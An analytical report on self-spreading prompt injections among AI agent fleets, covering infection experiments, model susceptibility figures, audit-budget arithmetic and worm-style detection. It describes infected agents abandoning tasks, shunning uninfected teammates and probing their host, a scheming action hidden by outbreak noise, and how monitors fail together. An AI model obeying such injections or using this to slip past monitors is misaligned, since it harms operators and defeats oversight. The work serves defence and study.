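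To measure infection, the researchers told the agents near the end that their contexts were about to be wiped and gave them one last turn to write to memory. Another model scored each memory file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it advocated the idea, and only a 3 counted as an infection. This is a strict standard for measuring spread, because an agent that only retold the whale message to its teammates scored 1, even though it would still have exposed them to the message.

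Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. A harmful one, the idea of AI supremacy, infected agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The comparison somewhat favours the resistant models, because the researchers developed the harmful payloads against Gemini 3 Flash after their attempts with Haiku failed. Infected Gemini agents sometimes abandoned their assigned work and discussed converting or shutting out uninfected teammates. They rarely did anything seriously harmful, though in one of 20 trials an agent probed the cloud service that hosted it.

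The study compared two network layouts. In the first, the first agent could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. Far fewer agents were infected in the second layout because the payload usually failed at the second hop. In the first layout, the first agent did much of the infecting itself, so a high number of infections there does not show that R was above 1. The payloads may also have been poorly suited to the second layout, since the researchers had developed them in the first, where a payload could score well even if the agents that read it didn't pass it on.

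How the agents are connected can matter as much as the wording of the injection. In a pipeline where each agent feeds only the next one, R cannot be higher than 1, however persuasive the injection is. If agents share a channel where one message reaches 50 of them, an injection that succeeds 5% of the time has an R of 2.5.

### Chains of agents with wiped contexts

The second experiment tested whether a payload could keep spreading without its original source. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each and then lost their contexts. They kept only their files, including a personality file that loaded at every start, as in OpenClaw. Infected agents then each met new, uninfected agents, and the process repeated. The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and estimated p as the share that led to an infection.

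Besides payloads that spread ideas, the researchers tested four that asked an agent to take an action, from creating a file with a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. With these four, an agent counted as infected if its files contained enough of the payload to make it spread the text after waking up. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed about constant.

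Agents spread the infection more often when they saved the payload in their personality file. About 88% of infected agents did so, and they infected the next agent 55% of the time. The others saved it elsewhere and succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they failed to pass it on after waking. Together, these figures imply that the overall chance of infecting the next agent, p, is about 0.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the rule that a mind virus tends to grow exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, which here means more than two.

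All four payloads also survived 20 hops in a separate test. The test's design made this likely, because each hop consisted of 20 meetings and only one had to succeed. If p is 0.5, the chance that all 20 meetings in a hop fail is about one in a million. A chain with only one meeting per hop would have the same chance of getting through all 20 hops. The researchers also deleted every file except the one describing the agent's personality, so the payload always travelled in the file where it worked best. Some of the altered payloads at the end of the test infected more agents than the originals did, which suggests that an injection can become more contagious as it spreads.

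Ideas were less stable than actions. In some chains, the infection rate held steady while the message changed. For instance, a payload about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the agents' Linux servers.

Agents with an empty personality file were more susceptible to infection, while those with programming tasks often got sidetracked and did not pass the payload on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.

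More capable models were not always less susceptible to the action payloads. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI supremacy in the team experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. It deleted the payload from its own file and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but less so when its personality file was empty.

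### A short warning and the authors' verdict

The most effective protection was a short paragraph at the end of the personality file. It warned the agent about self-spreading ideas and told it to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote the paragraph in a single draft, and it stopped the action payloads completely. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the payload. The warning therefore lowers p and can also shorten D.

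The researchers then spent 15 generations developing payloads against agents with the warning. They tested more than 150 payloads, and none spread beyond one hop. The best one spread that far only about 5% of the time. A self-propagating text has to include a request to pass it on, and the warning targets that request.

However, this test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might get around the warning. The warning could also cause problems in a real fleet, where a coordinating agent may have good reasons to ask other agents to follow an instruction and pass it on.

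A social network was much harder to infect than a chain of private conversations. The researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not find a payload that spread to a second agent through posts alone. They had partial success on Gemini 3 Flash when a conventional script overwrote the agent's personality file, and about 60% of those attempts spread the infection one hop.

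The researchers also searched posts from the real Moltbook up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they found roughly 2,000 attempts to spread something like a mind virus among about 700,000 posts. A few accounts wrote most of the posts in each cluster. In the most prominent case, some other agents reposted the message, but activity ended soon after seven automated accounts stopped posting, as expected if R was well below 1. The search started from explicit phrases, such as requests to repost, so it may have missed subtler attempts.

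Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited risk". Effective payloads take a fair amount of resources to make and often fail on other models. In many current systems, attackers also have easier options, such as flooding a social network with posts or compromising one agent on a machine that all the others share. The researchers expect the risk to grow if companies use more specialised agents, since an attacker might then have to go through several agents to reach one with valuable permissions.

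That verdict seems reasonable for the attacks they tested. But they did not use the strongest known prompt injections, and most of their experiments involved two fairly susceptible models and short interactions. The study therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve or estimate R in a working fleet.

### Success rates against newer models

Companies report much lower success rates for their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of direct injections from an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red. One type of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 at least 95% of the time worked on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the newer model, so a different attacker might do better. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections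 still succeeded.

The security firm Gray Swan tested models from different companies against indirect injections, which sit in content that the agent reads. This is closer to what an agent would face from a worm. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, and its own model had the lowest rate.

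Software around the model can lower the success rate of attacks further. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without additional safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

The newest figures are for GPT-6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness at 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. A worm would normally use indirect injections, for which the failure rate is about 2.9%.

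The table shows how each of these rates would affect spread if it were the value of p. The last column gives the total number of agents that an infected agent would have to contact while infectious for R to reach 1.

| Model and test | Success rate | Contacts needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test, one attempt | 0.2% | 500 |
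| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect injections | 2.9% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent without added safeguards | 3.7% | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "stronger" injections | 3.8% | 26 |
| Chain of agents in the mind-virus study | about 50% | 2 |

The tests of newer models measured whether an agent obeyed an injection, not whether it also copied the injection to another agent. Copying can also fail, so an actual worm would probably need more contacts to spread. An agent that answers emails may never contact 35 others while it is infected, but a large fleet could still reach the thresholds because thousands of instances might read a single note in shared memory.

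### One model or several

The thresholds also assume that each copy of a model fails independently. But copies of the same model tend to react alike, so an injection may infect either all the agents in a single-model fleet or none of them.

Suppose injections succeed against a model 3% of the time and each infected agent contacts ten others. If every text has a 3% chance of working on each copy of the model, an infected agent infects 0.3 others on average (R = 0.3), and every outbreak dies out. But the average success rate would also be 3% if three texts out of 100 worked on every copy and the other 97 worked on none. R would then be 10 for those three texts, and an attacker would only need to find one of them. A benchmark that reports only the average success rate cannot distinguish these cases. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since AgentWorm often succeeded on a second or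 third attempt after failing on the first.

The same similarity helps the operator when a defence works. Moving the whole fleet to a more resistant model, or adding a warning to every agent's standing instructions, lowers p everywhere at once. Susceptibility to attack can differ widely between models, and even between configurations of one model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models in which attackers tried to talk a model into harmful answers over several turns. The highest success rate was 88%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and turning reasoning on cut it roughly in half. These were attacks by a user in a chat, not injections.

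A mixed fleet slows an infection because some contacts reach agents that resist it. If half of the agents run on a model that is immune to a particular injection, and agents contact each other at random, R falls by half. An R of 1.8 would fall to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. To stop an outbreak this way, the share of immune agents has to be at least 1 − 1/R, which is about 21% when R is 1.26 and 80% when R is 5.

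This protection is weaker if an attacker can write one injection that works on several models. When Gu and colleagues split a population equally between two models and used an image designed for both, it infected nearly all the agents. In the mind-virus study, action payloads developed against Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. Mixing also helps less when agents on the same model mostly talk to each other. If one department's 500 agents run on a susceptible model and share a channel, resistant agents elsewhere in the company do little to slow the spread within that department.

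## What a fixed audit budget catches when attacks are rare and when they come in thousands

When an infection spreads through a fleet, the number of harmful actions can rise from almost none to thousands within days, while the number of reviewers stays the same. Designers of monitoring systems have mostly worried about attacks so rare that false alarms far outnumber them. They designed audit budgets around that problem, so the budgets work poorly in an outbreak.

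### The base-rate problem

Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do about 10,000 of the healthy ones. The share of people who have the disease is the *base rate*, and ignoring it is the *base-rate fallacy*.

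*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small organisation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records contain traces of an intrusion. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

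The officer needs to know how likely it is that an alarm is real. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

The numerator is the share of records that are intrusive and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also raise one. P(I) is 0.00002 and P(not I) is 0.99998, so the false alarm rate, P(A|not I), largely determines the result. If the software detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it detects only 70% of intrusions, 58% are real. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection.

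Axelsson thought that even if only half of a system's alarms were false, it would be close to useless. He was extrapolating from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, most of whom would have lost faith in a device that was wrong so often. No one had run such experiments with security staff.

### One harmful action in a million

To apply the same arithmetic to a fleet of agents, suppose that 10,000 instances together take 1,000,000 actions a day. The monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Reviewers audit 1,000 flagged actions a day, chosen at random if more than 1,000 are flagged, and always judge correctly. At five minutes per audit, this is full-time work for about ten people.

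On a quiet day, one instance takes one harmful action, perhaps because the model is scheming, and the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms. The reviewers can read all or nearly all of the alerts, so they find the harmful action whenever the monitor flags it, which is about 80% of the time. (Slightly more than 1,000 alerts arrive on some days, which lowers the figure by about a percentage point.) The budget works as intended, even though only about one alert in 1,250 is real and the reviewers spend almost all their time on harmless actions.

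These assumptions are generous. In its risk report on the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic says its offline monitors flag between 0.3% and 1.2% of internal traffic, depending on the monitor and its version. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the example fleet would produce 10,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers would catch the single harmful action only 8% of the time. Anthropic therefore uses an automated second stage, which discards 95% of the flags from one of the monitors. People then review about 50 cases a week, but each case is a whole transcript, which probably takes much longer to read than a single action.

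### Twenty thousand harmful actions in a day

Now suppose that a self-propagating injection has infected 2,000 of the 10,000 instances, and each infected instance takes ten harmful actions during the day. That makes 20,000 harmful actions out of 1,000,000. The monitor flags 16,000 of them, along with 980 of the 980,000 harmless ones, for a total of 16,980 alerts.

The reviewers can read 1,000 of these, or 5.9%. Since the monitor flagged only 80% of the harmful actions, the reviewers catch about 4.7% of them (0.8 × 5.9%). They find 942 harmful actions and miss 19,058. But because about 94% of their audits uncover real harm, a manager who judged the monitoring by that percentage would conclude that it was working better than ever.

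The change is gradual. In the table, the monitor and the budget stay the same and only the number of harmful actions varies.

| Harmful actions in the day | Alerts | Share of harmful actions caught | Share of audits that find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1,080 | 74% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1,799 | 44% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 4,995 | 16% | 80% |
| 20,000 | 16,980 | 4.7% | 94% |

In the example, half of the alerts are real at about 1,250 harmful actions, a base rate of one-eighth of one percent. Axelsson believed that intrusions would have to reach a base rate of perhaps 30% before they affected his calculation, and that an organisation in that state would obviously be in serious trouble. At 2% in the example, false alarms hardly matter, and the number of audits limits how many harmful actions are caught.

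An unflagged action is also more likely to be harmful during an outbreak. Axelsson found that when intrusions are rare, a record without an alarm is almost certainly harmless, even if the detector is mediocre. On the quiet day in the example, about one unflagged action in five million is harmful. On the outbreak day, the monitor misses 4,000 harmful actions, or one in every 246 unflagged actions.

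The reviewers may still notice the outbreak. Even seven audits that day, roughly Anthropic's rate of 50 a week, would almost certainly turn up at least one injected action. But the budget is too small to find most of the harmful actions one at a time. Auditing all 16,980 alerts in a day would take about 177 people instead of ten, and they would still miss the 4,000 unflagged actions.

### An unrelated case on the same day

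Suppose one uninfected instance takes a scheming action on the day of the outbreak. The monitor is just as likely to flag it as before, but that alert is now one of about 17,000. The chance that reviewers find it falls from 80% to about 4.7%.

This displacement may be worse than missing most of the injected actions. A reviewer who finds one injected action learns something about the other 19,999, because they share a cause. The scheming action has no duplicates, so the operator learns nothing about it if nobody reads its alert. The injection can hide the scheming even if the two are unrelated.

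The size of the effect depends on how reviewers choose among the alerts. The example assumes they choose at random, but many operators would start with the highest suspicion scores. If the injected actions all score higher than the scheming one, reviewers would use all 1,000 audits on them, and the scheming action's chance of discovery would fall to zero. If the injected actions look like routine emails and barely pass the threshold, while the scheming action scores well above them, reviewers would read the scheming action first and its chance would stay at 80%. A schemer would presumably try to make its actions look ordinary, so an operator shouldn't count on them scoring that high.

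Reviewers could avoid much of the displacement by treating near-identical alerts as one case, though they would need software to recognise the copies. They would then have about as many cases to review as on a quiet day.

### What overload does to reviewers

The example also assumes that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. The best evidence about reviewer fatigue and error comes from *security operations centres*, the teams that watch a company's computers for attacks. Their analysts have worked with a fixed audit budget for decades, deciding which of the alerts raised by their software deserve attention.

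*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) estimates that a typical large company's security operations centre receives more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false positives. The example fleet would produce that many in a day during an outbreak. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. These two figures probably measure different things. An alert that correctly reports an unusual login isn't a false positive, but it has no link to an attack if the login came from an employee on holiday.

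The same survey defines an *uninvestigated rate*, the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision. For the example fleet, this rate is close to zero on a quiet day and 94% during the outbreak. An operator can track it without knowing which alerts are real, and it gives an earlier warning than the share of productive audits, which appears to improve as an outbreak worsens.

People also judge less well under such a load. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes *alert fatigue* as the combined effect of many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure, and says it makes analysts less attentive and less consistent. Axelsson mentions a similar problem from a 1948 source on burglar alarms, in which guards used to false alarms during working hours react more slowly to a real one.

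Most of this evidence concerns too many false alarms, as on the quiet day, and it may not apply unchanged to a day when 94% of alerts are real. Reviewers would have good reason to take those alerts seriously, but after reading a few hundred copies of the same incident, they might start to confirm them on sight. A hurried reviewer could then file the scheming action with the others, so the 4.7% is probably an upper estimate for that action.

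### Holding every flagged action

An operator could hold each flagged action until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer could then prevent damage, rather than only limit it after the action has happened. OpenAI's monitoring for developers who build on its models works after the fact. Its guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo its earlier actions.

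In the example, holding every flagged action would prevent 16,000 of the 20,000 harmful ones, regardless of how many the reviewers could read. The drawback is delay, because 15,980 actions would still be waiting after the first day, which is 16 days of work. The fleet's ordinary false alarms already use up the whole audit budget, so the queue would not shrink even if the outbreak ended that night. The operator would have to bring in more reviewers or clear the queue without reading it.

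The number of alerts and the number of harmful actions that get through both depend on whether an instance keeps working while a flagged action waits for review. If it does, it can attempt nine more harmful actions that day, and each may add to the queue. If the whole instance stops, the 2,000 infected instances produce about 2,000 alerts instead of 16,000, because each one stops at its first flagged action. With a monitor that has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, about 500 harmful actions would get through instead of 4,000. The stopped instances would also no longer send the injection to others.

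Stopping whole instances interrupts a lot of harmless work on ordinary days. An instance that takes 100 harmless actions in a day has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, so nearly a tenth of the fleet would halt each day. If reviewers responded quickly, each halted instance might lose about an hour. In an outbreak, these instances would wait for review behind 2,000 infected ones, and false alarms would add more to the queue every day. In some systems, the stop is permanent. According to OpenAI's guide, developers have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring has stopped.

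The operator could also do without reviewers and let the monitor block whatever it flags. This stops the same 16,000 actions without a queue, but on a quiet day it blocks at least 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. Operators seem unwilling to accept that. Anthropic's online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, while the monitor in the example raises false alarms roughly 47 times as often. A threshold as strict as Anthropic's protects agents' work, but it probably lets through more of the mildly suspicious actions that a well-written injection tends to produce.

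### Raising the threshold

A natural response to too many alerts is to flag only the most suspicious actions. Suppose a higher threshold flags 50% of harmful actions and 0.01% of harmless ones. On a quiet day, the reviewers then receive about 100 alerts instead of 1,000, but they catch the single harmful action only 50% of the time.

During the outbreak, the higher threshold produces 10,000 real alerts and 98 false ones. The reviewers can read 9.9% of these alerts, so they catch about 5% of the harmful actions, compared with 4.7% at the lower threshold. In exchange for this small gain, the operator loses three-eighths of the catch rate on quiet days.

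Even with a perfect monitor, 1,000 audits could uncover at most 1,000 of the 20,000 harmful actions, or 5%. Better monitors and stricter thresholds help when they remove false alarms, but only 6% of the alerts on the day of the outbreak are false. To keep alerts within the budget, the threshold would have to be high enough to flag at most 5% of the injected actions. If it treated other harmful actions the same way, a scheming action on any day of the year would have at most a 5% chance of being discovered.

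A threshold that rises with the number of alerts is a little better, because it has no effect on quiet days. It would still discard thousands of real alerts during an outbreak, and an operator who saw only the shorter queue might not realise how many.

### Sampling at random

If reviewers ignored the suspicion scores and read actions chosen at random, they would miss almost all the harmful ones. A thousand audits cover 0.1% of the day's actions, so they have a 0.1% chance of including the single harmful action on a quiet day and would find about 20 of the 20,000 during the outbreak.

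Those 20 do show, however, that about 2% of all actions are harmful, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. The flagged alerts can't show this, because the monitor's scores determined which actions got into the sample. Random audits also work if the monitor has a blind spot and flags none of the injected actions.

An operator might therefore set aside 100 of the 1,000 audits for random cases. This would lower the quiet-day catch rate from 80% to about 72%, but it would give the operator an 87% chance of seeing at least one injected action on the day of the outbreak, even if the monitor missed all of them. Earlier on, if only 20 instances are infected and each takes ten harmful actions, the chance is only about 2%.

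Anthropic samples some of its traffic for a different reason, the cost of monitoring all of it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor examines 25% of the consequential tool calls made through common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

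At that rate, a single harmful call has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If an agent makes 1,000 calls in a long episode, there is an 86% chance that the monitor examines at least one, though that call may look innocent by itself. In an outbreak of 20,000 harmful calls, the monitor would examine about 40. Thin sampling will therefore probably miss a rare action, but it is much less of a handicap against common ones. It cannot catch activity that nobody records. The same review describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, outside the automated monitoring. People found out because the jobs were gone, and Anthropic has no monitoring record to confirm its view that the deletion was a mistake.

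### Adding automated reviewers

A language model can read alerts much faster than a person. While assessing four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search picked out. A team reading 1,000 transcripts a day would need about 25 years to review that many. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This result can't show how many incidents Claude overlooked, and an earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

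How much an automated reviewer helps depends on what it is allowed to do. Suppose one reads every alert in the example, confirms 90% of the harmful actions and dismisses 95% of the harmless ones. If it only filters alerts for people, it helps a lot on a quiet day by cutting false alarms from 1,000 to about 50, though it also lowers the chance of catching the single harmful action from 80% to 72%. During the outbreak, it still passes on 14,449 alerts, nearly all of them real. People can read only 1,000 of these, so they catch about 5% of the harmful actions, the same as without the reviewer.

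If the system holds each flagged action until the automated reviewer decides, and the reviewer can block actions by itself, it stops 14,400 of the 20,000 harmful actions and blocks about 49 harmless ones. This is the only one of these measures that stops most of the harmful actions without a long queue or a thousand wrongly blocked actions a day. The human reviewers could then check a sample of its decisions. But 5,600 harmful actions still go through, and the operator has handed most decisions to a model that nobody can supervise closely at that speed.

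In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) audited agents' records selectively, which reduced the number of automated audits per run from 8.15 to 2.33, while detection fell from 81.5% to 72.8%. Each audit used about 6,000 tokens. At that rate, an automated reviewer would need about 6 billion tokens to read every action the example fleet takes in a day, but only about 100 million to read the alerts from the outbreak. A company that runs 10,000 agents could probably afford to review every alert, but perhaps not every action.

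Each extra stage can also discard something important. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many computing jobs at once. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a person, probably because the second stage focuses on the behaviour Anthropic considers most dangerous. For this reason, GovAI recommends that companies report the share of test attacks that reach human review. It also recommends that they report how long detection takes. This matters especially for a self-propagating injection, because an infection that doubles every seven hours grows more than tenfold in a day.

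### Why the average is a poor guide

Operators tend to base an audit budget on the number of cases they normally see. This is reasonable if instances misbehave independently, because the daily number then stays close to its average. If their misbehavior is correlated, the number varies much more.

Let N be the number of instances and p the chance that any one of them misbehaves on a given day. (In the formula for R, p meant the chance of infection per contact.) The average number that misbehave is Np. Let ρ, the Greek letter rho, be the correlation between any two instances, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always behave alike. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

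Variance = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The N instances each add p(1 − p) to the variance, and the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of instances each add ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between any two instances. A fleet of 10,000 has almost 100 million such pairs, so even a small ρ has a large effect on the variance.

If N is 10,000 and p is 0.001, ten instances misbehave on an average day. If there is no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3, and an operator who can deal with 20 misbehaving instances a day can then handle them all on more than 99% of days. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 32, although the average is still ten.

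A count can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation three times the average means that many days have few cases or none and a few have a great many. The formula doesn't determine the exact pattern, so the table gives the simplest one for each value of ρ, in which nothing happens on most days and a shared cause affects many instances at once on the others. The average is always ten.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation | A pattern that fits |
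|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | About ten instances misbehave every day |
| 0.01 | 32 | 110 instances, one day in 11 |
| 0.2 | 141 | 2,000 instances, one day in 200 |
| 1 | 316 | All 10,000 instances, one day in 1,000 |

With a ρ of 0.01 and this pattern, an operator who can deal with 20 instances a day has nothing to do on ten days out of 11. On the remaining day, 110 instances misbehave, which is 90 more than the operator can deal with. All the misbehaviour falls on such days, so the operator misses 82% of it over the year, even with a capacity of twice the daily average.

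The third pattern is the outbreak in the worked example. An operator who relied on past records could easily fail to anticipate it. If such a day occurs once in 200 days on average, the chance of seeing none in 90 days is about 64%, so three calm months are weak evidence about whether the instances are independent. Giving many instances the same test injection in a safe environment and counting how many comply would be more informative.

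Ten permanent reviewers can't handle a day that needs 177 by working a little harder, and employing 177 people for a day that comes twice a year would be wasteful. An operator could arrange for staff from other teams to help on short notice, as hospitals do for major accidents. Those staff would need training, and they would still have to read thousands of alerts about the same incident unless something grouped them.

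False alarms can be correlated too. If an update to a common tool makes a harmless command look suspicious, thousands of instances may trigger the monitor on the same morning. A sudden jump in alerts is a reason to look at a few immediately, but it doesn't prove that an injection is spreading.

### Monitors that fail together

The monitor's 80% detection rate is also an average over many kinds of harmful action. The 20,000 actions in the outbreak are nearly identical, so a monitor may well flag all of them or none. Suppose it flags every copy of four injections out of five and misses every copy of the fifth. In four outbreaks out of five, reviewers would then receive 20,980 alerts and catch 4.8% of the harmful actions.

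In the fifth outbreak, the monitor raises only its 980 false alarms. It raises about 1,000 on a normal day, and random variation of 30 or so either way is common, so the day looks ordinary. The reviewers read every alert, find nothing wrong, and would still catch an unrelated scheming action 80% of the time, but 20,000 harmful actions go ahead. Averaged over all outbreaks, the catch rate is 3.8%, not much lower than the 4.7% in the original calculation, but the rate in outbreaks like this one is zero. Holding actions would stop all 20,000 in most outbreaks but none in outbreaks like this one, and stopping whole instances would not help with an injection that the monitor never flags.

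A second monitor adds less protection when it misses the same injections as the first. If two monitors each miss 20% of injections independently, only 4% get past both. But *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) finds that monitors reading the same poisoned text can fail together, and that in the worst case adding the second leaves the miss rate at 20%. An automated reviewer that reads the infected agent's messages to decide whether an alert is real may have the same problem. A second check adds more protection if it relies on something the injection can't alter, such as a fixed rule about which addresses may receive files or a log that agents can't edit.

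## Finding an outbreak by comparing instances

The harmful actions in an outbreak are linked, although the audit budget calculation counts each one as a separate case. A self-propagating injection has to put the same instructions in front of one agent after another, and each copy leaves a trace in a message, a file or a log. A reviewer has little to go on when one agent forwards an odd paragraph, but has reason to investigate when 40 agents forward it in one afternoon, even if the monitor gave every message a low suspicion score. Comparing instances is therefore the best answer to the overload problem, and network engineers worked out much of the method two decades ago.

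### Counting copies on a campus network

In 2001, the Code Red worm took more than 14 hours to infect the computers vulnerable to it. Eighteen months later, the Slammer worm took less than ten minutes. Security experts could need hours or days to isolate a new worm and work out how to recognise it. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) described Earlybird, a system that did this without human help. Earlybird relied on some part of a worm being the same in every copy, and on ordinary traffic rarely carrying the same string of data from many senders to many receivers.

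Earlybird read the traffic passing through a router at the University of California, San Diego, which served about 5,000 computers. It cut the data into overlapping strings of 40 bytes and counted how often each one appeared. Most content is unique, so a threshold of three appearances within a minute removed nearly everything. For each remaining string, Earlybird counted the distinct senders and distinct receivers over several hours and raised an alarm when both counts reached 30. Counting them separately helps distinguish an outbreak from a popular mailing list, which also delivers the same text to many people but from only one or two mail servers.

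The threshold of 30 made detection slower but reduced false alarms. With a threshold of two senders and two receivers, Earlybird detected Slammer within a second, but more than 1,000 strings met the threshold after ten minutes, most of them probably harmless. With a threshold of 30, detection took up to five seconds, and only five or six strings qualified, two of which belonged to live worms. Over eight months, Earlybird detected every worm outbreak reported on the public security mailing lists. One of these worms, Kibvu.B, made only 37 attempts to infect other computers in 40 minutes, but that was enough for Earlybird to detect it.

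Earlybird could not process every string at full speed, so it kept one in 64, selected by content. It therefore counted either every copy of a string or none, whereas random sampling would have missed most copies of any given string. All worms known at the time contained at least 400 bytes of constant code, so Earlybird had a 99.6% chance of tracking at least one string from each.

### Messages, memory entries and tool calls

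An operator could apply the same steps to a fleet of agents.

| Step in Earlybird | Equivalent in a fleet |
|---|---|
| Cut packets into 40-byte strings | Cut messages, memory entries and tool calls into overlapping sequences of perhaps ten words |
| Count how often each string appears | Count how often each sequence appears, over days instead of a minute |
| Count distinct senders | Count the instances that wrote the sequence |
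| Count distinct receivers | Count the instances that loaded it into their contexts |
| Ignore known harmless strings | Ignore standing instructions, templates and email signatures |

Messages are the simplest case, since each has a sender and recipients. An agent may write a memory entry days before any instance reads it, so the operator has to log when instances load files as well as when they change them. For tool calls, the repeated item may be very short. A worm that travels as a link may repeat only a web address, and the only sign of a harmful task may be that many instances send files to the same unfamiliar destination.

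One advantage a fleet operator has over a network engineer is a record of what each instance read before it wrote something. If a coordinating agent sends an announcement to 1,000 others, the text has one writer and 1,000 readers. If 1,000 instances open the same poisoned web page, the page's text also has many readers but few writers inside the fleet. An infection that copies itself keeps turning readers into writers, so the most informative count is the number of instances that read a passage and later wrote it.

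Papadopoulos and colleagues did something similar when they searched Moltbook for mind viruses. They grouped posts that shared a link or an unusual name, posts that shared a sequence of ten words, and posts with similar meanings. All three methods found essentially the same groups, which is encouraging for the simpler methods. The groups looked like successful infections until the researchers checked who had written the posts and when. Counting copies can identify a common text, but someone still has to find out who is copying it and why.

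### Comparing what an agent reads with what it writes

A second method looks for copying inside a single agent. It also has a precedent in network security, where programs on individual computers checked for software that sent out data straight from the memory that had just received it. Cohen and colleagues built an equivalent, the Virtual Donkey, to detect their worm Morris II.

The guardrail compares each finished draft with the ten or so emails that the assistant had as background, using three standard measures of how much wording two texts share. It passes the highest score on each measure to a small statistical classifier, which predicts whether the draft contains a copied injection. If the classifier flags the draft, the guardrail warns the user before the email goes out. The check adds little delay because it needs no further call to a language model.

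Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 drafts from Enron mailboxes, half of them infected. It caught every infected draft and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. They then tested it on worms and emails that were not in its training data. The middle columns of the table show its results at the default setting, and the last column shows the false alarm rate at a setting strict enough to catch every infected draft.

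| Test | Infected drafts caught | False alarms | False alarms if it must catch all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that imitates a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82% |
| Worm that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 88% |
| Worms with 20 other opening texts | 98.8% | 2.6% | 49% |
| Same worm, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86% |

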